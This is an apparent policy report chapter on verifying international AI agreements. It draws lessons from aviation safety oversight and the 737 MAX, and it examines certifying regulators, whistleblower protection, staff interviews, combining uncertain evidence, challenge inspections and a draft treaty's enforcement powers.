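In 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up procedures for examining foreign airlines, and in 1994 it began disclosing its ratings of foreign regulators, according to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022). It assesses any country whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or share flights with American carriers. The FAA checks whether the country's regulator meets ICAO's standards, not the FAA's own rules (AviTrader, 2023). A country is rated Category 1 if its regulator meets those standards and Category 2 if it does not.

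The penalty is mild enough for the FAA to use on friendly countries. In October 2018 the FAA reassessed Costa Rica, which had been in Category 1 since 1996, and found its oversight deficient. Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows that by April 2025 Costa Rica was back in Category 1, while Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states were in Category 2.

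The European Union goes further and can ban every airline licensed by a national regulator that cannot do its job, including airlines that have never flown to Europe. In June 2026 its list of banned airlines contained 154 names, according to FlyMag: 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 from Russia and six banned individually.

Kyrgyzstan took almost 20 years to get its airlines off the EU's ban list. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in October 2006, according to Gate Checked (2026), and an ICAO audit in 2016 led to a significant safety concern. Trager and colleagues report that experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train Kyrgyz officials on site, while France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. That work resolved the concern, but the EU kept its ban. As part of its effort to get off the list, the Kyrgyz regulator suspended the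 licences of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation (2026). The EU lifted the ban in June 2026.

The Kyrgyz case shows that a weak regulator can improve when it has help and a reason to use it. It also shows that passing the international body's check does not oblige anyone to reopen a market. The European Commission says the mere prospect of a ban leads countries to tighten their oversight. This is plausible, but the Commission runs the list and has an interest in saying so.

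### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The FAA had long let manufacturers do part of its checking. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives acted on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing certified 96 per cent of the MAX's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the representatives reported undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

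Other regulators had largely relied on the American approval, as the division of duties encourages them to do. After the second crash they stopped deferring to the FAA, and China grounded the MAX after one day, the EU after two and the FAA after three. European officials then reviewed the design themselves before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021.

In 2020 the US Congress passed a law that limits manufacturers' self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthens whistleblower protections. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early attempt to apply the case to AI, concludes that governments come under intense pressure to let the companies they regulate do the checking, and that they need to fund regulators at the full cost of the work. It proposes moving the checking to independent private regulators, which governments would still have to oversee.

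An ICAO audit would probably not have prevented the crashes. Auditors assess whether a regulator has the staff and procedures to supervise those who carry out checks on its behalf, and they do not examine the software in a particular aircraft. A supervisory body that audited only governments would likewise not examine individual AI models.

AI companies have more freedom than Boeing had, because no American regulator has to approve a model before its release, and the companies will pay their own auditors under the White House accord. Dario Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside laboratories is better, as long as an outside organisation employs them. If the company controlled the evaluators' pay and careers, they would be in much the same position as Boeing's representatives.

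### Certifying governments for AI

The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify countries whose laws met agreed standards and whose regulators could enforce them. One version of those standards would require countries to license large training runs, the companies behind them and the data centres where they take place. The example thresholds are 10^24 FLOP for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. But 1,000 H100s at 35 per cent efficiency could do 10^24 FLOP in 33 days, so an operator could train a model that required a licence in a data centre just small enough to be exempt.

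Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. In the stricter version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Punishment would then be the default, so governments would need political will to stop it, instead of needing it to punish each violation, as is usual. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch and that it could collapse if one important market left.

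Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries that neglect them. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. It is much harder to establish whether this has reduced money laundering.

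Under the proposal, the international body would also inspect companies on behalf of countries that could never build their own AI regulator, and those countries' governments would impose any penalties. Haydn Belfield's later Secure Chips Agreement also ties chip imports to certification.

### Leverage over the leading states

Like Belfield's plan, this one has little leverage over the United States and China, the countries that most need checking, because neither needs imported chips as much as Malaysia does. Certification also might not bring China any more chips. Trager and colleagues expect it to be necessary for exports but not sufficient, because the existing restrictions also serve other purposes. China would be opening its regulator to an audit for little in return.

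Closing markets has worked against a leading state at least once, when other countries grounded the 737 MAX. They could do so because an aircraft has to land on their territory. A government would find it much harder to block an AI service delivered over the internet, or to find out which AI system helped design an imported product. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls would have to adapt.

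They also admit that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or atomic power. Each would suspect the others of using the monitoring body to learn its companies' secrets. They propose making each national regulator a "firewall" that inspects companies and passes on as little as possible. This would protect secrets but recreate the reliance on a home regulator that failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The firewall would be hard to maintain even while the body was writing its rules, because setting a sensible compute threshold requires knowing how efficient the best algorithms have become. A state could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but its rivals would have little reason to agree.

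The scheme covers only civilian AI, just as the treaty behind ICAO excludes military aircraft. It does not apply to models that an army or intelligence service builds for itself. An audit of China's regulator would reveal nothing about a secret government data centre, which only the searches described earlier could find.

Auditors also need an agreed standard. Governments founded ICAO in 1944, so its standards had decades to develop before the audit programme began. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions regulate much the same subjects but in very different ways. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical trigger. An auditor could compare the others' requirements but could not measure them all on one scale.

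The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that several overlapping institutions will govern AI, because the problems are too varied and rivalry between states is too strong for one body to handle. Trager and colleagues' proposal allows for this, since it would let a small group of countries start early and set stricter rules among themselves.

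### What aviation has that nuclear safeguards lack

ICAO has audited the United States, China and every other member except Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. But nuclear inspectors see only selected sites in the United States and China. The FAA rates China's aviation regulator, and had it in Category 1 in April 2025, during a bitter dispute over chips. Rivals can therefore grade each other's oversight when both want their aircraft to keep flying, though they have less to hide in aviation than in AI.

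Aviation penalties are also easier to use and reverse than nuclear ones. The IAEA has to rely on a Security Council that is often divided, whereas the FAA can freeze a country's new routes by itself and lift the freeze when that country's regulator improves.

Aviation regulators also learn from a long record of accidents, so they can direct their effort to the kinds that kill the most people. ICAO counted 85 airline accidents in 2025 on about 38 million flights, four of them fatal. A supervisory body for frontier AI would have only a handful of serious incidents to learn from, and companies have investigated many of these themselves. It would have to set many of its standards before it knew which failures mattered most.

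It could copy aviation's methods for collecting that record. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability, so that people are less afraid to report, and set up independent investigators. Countries would need to pay for those investigators. Accident investigation is the area in which ICAO's members score worst, at 56 per cent on average, because many still lack the laws, money and staff for it.

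## Deciding whether a rule has been broken

Meters, network taps and replayed training runs will all produce anomalies, which can have innocent causes. Before accusing a government, a supervisory body would want other evidence, and some of the best would come from people who had worked on the project. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, three of them human: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. None of the three needs new hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that they could be ready in under a year.

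### What insiders know

A large AI project needs many people, and all of them would have to keep quiet for it to stay secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably omit many of the people who build and maintain the data centres, supply equipment or handle purchasing. An engineer might notice that the team ran different code from the code it declared, and an electrician might know of a hall that is missing from the register. Cheating on the monitoring would involve still more people. Someone with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

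A government could respond by using a small, carefully vetted team and telling each member as little as possible. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. The number of witnesses will shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but would then be a potential witness.

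Whistleblowers may also come forward too late. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied well-known cases from 1978 to 2020, most of them American. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That was quick enough because the misconduct typically lasted about three years, but a frontier training run can finish in three months.

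Employers or others retaliated against the whistleblowers in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases, and at least four of the 30 received death threats. Beri and Baker chose their cases from lists of people who had succeeded in exposing something, so the sample cannot show how often an insider would expose a hidden training run.

### Protecting a witness from a state

Most whistleblower programmes rely on the government to protect employees from their company. Under an AI treaty, the government itself might be breaking the rules. Encrypted messages would be little help to an engineer if the state had compromised their computer or was filming their office.

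Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors secure. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a longer visit could not reveal who had reported a problem. Each employee could read the declarations about their own work on a closely guarded computer and tell the inspectors in private if something was wrong. Supervisors from both sides would sit where they could not see the screen. Inspectors could check published papers and social media to see whether the state had sent the right people. This might work for an AI laboratory, but a chipmaker such as TSMC has around 100,000 employees, too many for all of them to visit.

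Witnesses would also need protection afterwards. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cancel any contract that stopped them from reporting a violation, and would treat retaliation against them or their relatives as a violation. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum helps only people who can leave their country, so the secure building matters more for those still inside it.

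Rewards are more contentious. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. It has paid over $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Because AI whistleblowers may be giving up lucrative careers, Beri and Baker would pay them a larger share unless the penalties were very high. Scher and colleagues left payments out of their draft because governments might see them as bribes for citizens to betray their country. Staff would also have to read the reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people.

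### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a legitimate disclosure from a leak. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

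Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the evaluation group the company had let in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’*, 2026). The researchers' letter to OpenAI says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three fear their dismissal will discourage colleagues from raising concerns.

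OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI has not published the details. Mowshowitz finds that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record, but their belief is not evidence about what the three did.

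A treaty would need to let companies act against staff who give away secrets, or companies will not let inspectors in. It would also need to let staff answer an inspector's questions without guessing which answer could get them fired. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors and the inspected side agree in advance on what an employee may disclose. The OpenAI case suggests that an independent panel should also decide whether an employee has disclosed too much, because the employer has an interest in the answer.

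### Interviews and spies

Inspectors can learn things from interviews that employees did not mean to reveal. If a company says that a training run took 40 days, inspectors could ask several engineers separately when it started, when it crashed and who restarted it. If the run was invented, the engineers would all have to make up the same details. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

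Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might observe the interview to prevent misconduct. But a researcher is unlikely to expose a government while one of its officials is in the room. Lie detectors offer little help, because scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, although American intelligence agencies use them on their staff. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

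Intelligence agencies can act without the suspected state's consent, by intercepting messages, breaking into computers or recruiting officials. The IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, because states would not want to expose themselves to a new international spy agency. Countries with weak agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

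When an accusation rests on intelligence, the accuser controls the evidence. An agency may hold back a report to protect its source, or share only the reports that suit its government. Other states would then have to decide whether to believe an accusation they could not check.

### How weak signals combine

No single source of evidence is likely to be conclusive, so the supervisory body would have to judge how far several uncertain sources support each other. Suppose it reviews 1,000 cases, and in 20 of them a state really is hiding a training run. If one source raises an alarm in 80 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the innocent ones, it would flag 16 of the 20 hidden runs and 49 of the 980 innocent cases. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25 per cent, would be real.

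A second source, with the same error rates but independent of the first, then looks at those 65 cases. It flags about 13 of the 16 real ones and two or three of the 49 innocent ones. When both sources raise an alarm, the chance of a hidden run is therefore about 84 per cent. If the second source finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. The general rule is:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

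Here each alarm multiplies the odds by 16, from 1 in 49 against to 16 to 49, and then to 256 to 49.

The calculation works only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose an intelligence agency and a whistleblower office have both relied on the same disgruntled engineer. If the engineer is wrong, both are probably wrong. If the second source repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 90 per cent of its real ones, a second alarm raises the chance of a hidden run from 25 per cent to only 37 per cent.

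Shared weaknesses also cause sources to miss the same violations. Two independent sources that each miss a fifth of hidden runs would together miss only one in 25. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so adding interviews to a whistleblower programme might catch almost nothing new. Power meters and interviews make a better pair, because a state has to defeat them in different ways.

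The estimated probability of a violation also depends on how likely the assessor thought one was before the alarm. A government that put the chance of a hidden run at 20 per cent would raise it to 80 per cent after a single alarm, while one that started at 2 per cent would raise it to 25 per cent after the same alarm. Washington and Beijing could therefore accept the same evidence, calculate correctly and still disagree about whether to act.

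These rates are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them for AI monitoring. At these rates, acting whenever either source raised an alarm would catch about 19 of the 20 hidden runs, but would also mean acting on about 96 innocent cases. Acting only when both sources raised an alarm would catch only 13 hidden runs, along with two or three innocent cases. A sensible body would respond to a single alarm with a small step, such as a question, and reserve inspections for cases with more evidence.

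### From a question to an inspection

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Scher and colleagues set out the fullest procedure, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under their procedure, an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would make most decisions.

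| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | If the suspected state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any member state | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | The accuser can take the case to the Council |
| Challenge inspection | The Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the decision | The state breaks its duty to give access |
| Finding of a violation | The Council | No deadline | The Council can rule without its agreement, unless the state has a veto |
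| Penalties | The Council | No deadline | Other members can escalate |
| Sabotage, seizure or attack | Any member state with credible evidence | No waiting period in an emergency | The Council reviews the action afterwards |

The chemical weapons treaty allows ten days for clarification, and Scher and colleagues halved this to five days because AI moves faster. Even the shorter deadline assumes that the other government will respond. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

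Suppose an alarm comes on day 30 of a 90-day training run, and the suspected state gives an unconvincing explanation on day 35. If the Council takes a week to decide, inspectors can be at the site on day 43, with more than half of the run still to go. If the Council argues for two months, the run will be over before they arrive. The Council's decision has no deadline, so it is the step most likely to make the inspection useless.

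The consensus rule is an even bigger weakness. Unless an accused member has to stand aside, it would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. Scher suggests instead that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve search warrants. That would take the decision away from rival governments, though a country could still refuse to accept a judge.

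The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no state has ever asked for one. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating. Governments may also have feared being wrong in public or having to reveal their sources. An AI body could make inspections more routine by carrying out some every year at randomly chosen sites. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but only when there is credible information about a violation.

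During the 24 hours before inspectors get access, officials could watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove thousands of chips. But an operator could still erase records or send a copy of the weights over a network, so inspectors might find the chips without learning what they had computed.

Baker and colleagues suggest some measures that are stronger than a question but weaker than an inspection. The body could interview more staff, replay more of the declared work or put more analysts on the site. In extreme cases it could demand that the operator switch off some chips during the investigation. This would stop a suspected run at a known site, but a false alarm would be expensive. They assume that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so pausing 100,000 of them for a week would waste about $34 million of computing.

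They also note that a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a violation, and as a sign of a more serious one, as it does in nuclear inspections. This is fair only if a state that follows the rules can cooperate on terms it can accept. A state might have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of a military data centre even if it is breaking no AI rules there. Scher and colleagues would allow such sites more automated monitoring and less physical access for inspectors, which would make a refusal harder to justify.

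### What follows a violation

If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI chips or call for sanctions. Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a state could not build up a large violation out of many small, deniable ones. None of these measures would recover model weights that someone had already copied, but removing chips could still limit how many copies of the model a state could run.

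The draft would let any member take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes, against a state or company that is trying to build superintelligence. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had ended and accept a review by the Council. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way anyway, and that a clear threat of such action would deter cheating.

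By the earlier arithmetic, a state that attacked after one alarm would be wrong three times out of four, and one that waited for a second independent alarm would still be wrong about one time in six. The draft requires "credible evidence" but does not specify how probable the violation must be, and the attacking state would decide that alone.

### Would the United States and China accept inspection?

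The American and Chinese governments have both rejected even a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration said that America could not slow down because China was not, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, says that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Each country would also have to accept the same risk of spying that complicated the 1963 nuclear talks.

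The reason to expect agreement is that each country is exposed to the other's accidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident-warning system requires only that the two sides recognise shared vulnerabilities, not that they have strategic trust. Scher and colleagues think that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would accept far more. If a serious accident changed leaders' minds, inspections of commercial data centres would be the easiest to agree on. Inspections of military sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a training run, would be much harder.

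### Warning without limits

War on the Rocks describes a more modest deal in which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about every training run above a threshold and let a joint secretariat monitor it, but neither would have to limit its runs. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. The secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

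Declaring large training runs would suit two countries that expect to keep competing and doubt that a short lead would last. Neither would have to slow down, and neither would have to mobilise in an emergency because it had misread the other's plans. It would not suit a country that expected its lead to become permanent, because that country would gain more from surprising its rival than from being warned of its rival's plans. Declaring a run would not make a dangerous model safe, and better algorithms could let a developer train such a model in a run too small to declare.

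Warning still seems worth having if the leading country can be persuaded to give it. It would set up the registry, contacts and inspection procedure that any later limit would need. It would also show how often the monitoring raised false alarms, which governments should know before they penalize violations it detects.

### Can pressure bring China in?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. The United States has leverage because Chinese developers still rent large numbers of American chips abroad and Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines. Offering to drop the threat in return for inspections would also give China something to gain.

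However, Washington has already used much of this leverage through its export controls, so it may have to offer to lift restrictions as well as threaten new ones. China is also making more of its own chips each year. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that would stop it catching up. Beijing may see throttling as proof that safety is a pretext. If the pressure failed, it would push China towards domestic chips, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to count. The approach depends on Beijing believing that the restrictions would end if it complied.

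### Who would control the body?

China Daily, a state newspaper, called Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown a "self-serving bid for profit". The suspicion has some basis, because the draft treaty would let companies keep selling their existing models while nobody could train a larger one. This would protect a company that had a strong model when the treaty began from new competitors. Supporters can reply that a limit on large training runs falls first on the companies that do the most of them. Small developers would escape most monitoring, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's lead.

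Concentrated political power is a more serious objection. The Council could change the treaty by consensus, cap chip production and call for sanctions, and the CTB, its technical body, would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments. Baker and colleagues want at least to limit monitoring to large-scale computing and to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards would stop one government from misusing the system against another, but they would be weaker if the two leading powers agreed to use it against everyone else.

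### What other states would gain

Most countries make neither frontier models nor advanced chips, but they could still be harmed by AI accidents elsewhere. Joining the draft treaty would make it easier for them to buy AI chips, since members could normally trade with each other, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. They would also benefit from American and Chinese monitoring that they could not carry out themselves.

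In return, members outside the Council would accept rules they could not change. They could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council would decide. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and hand over or disable its large AI clusters. For Malaysia, that could mean losing the data centres that make membership attractive.

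Smaller states would have more reason to join if they shared the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers. An engineer in Shenzhen or San Francisco might speak more freely to a Kenyan or a Norwegian than to an official from the rival power.
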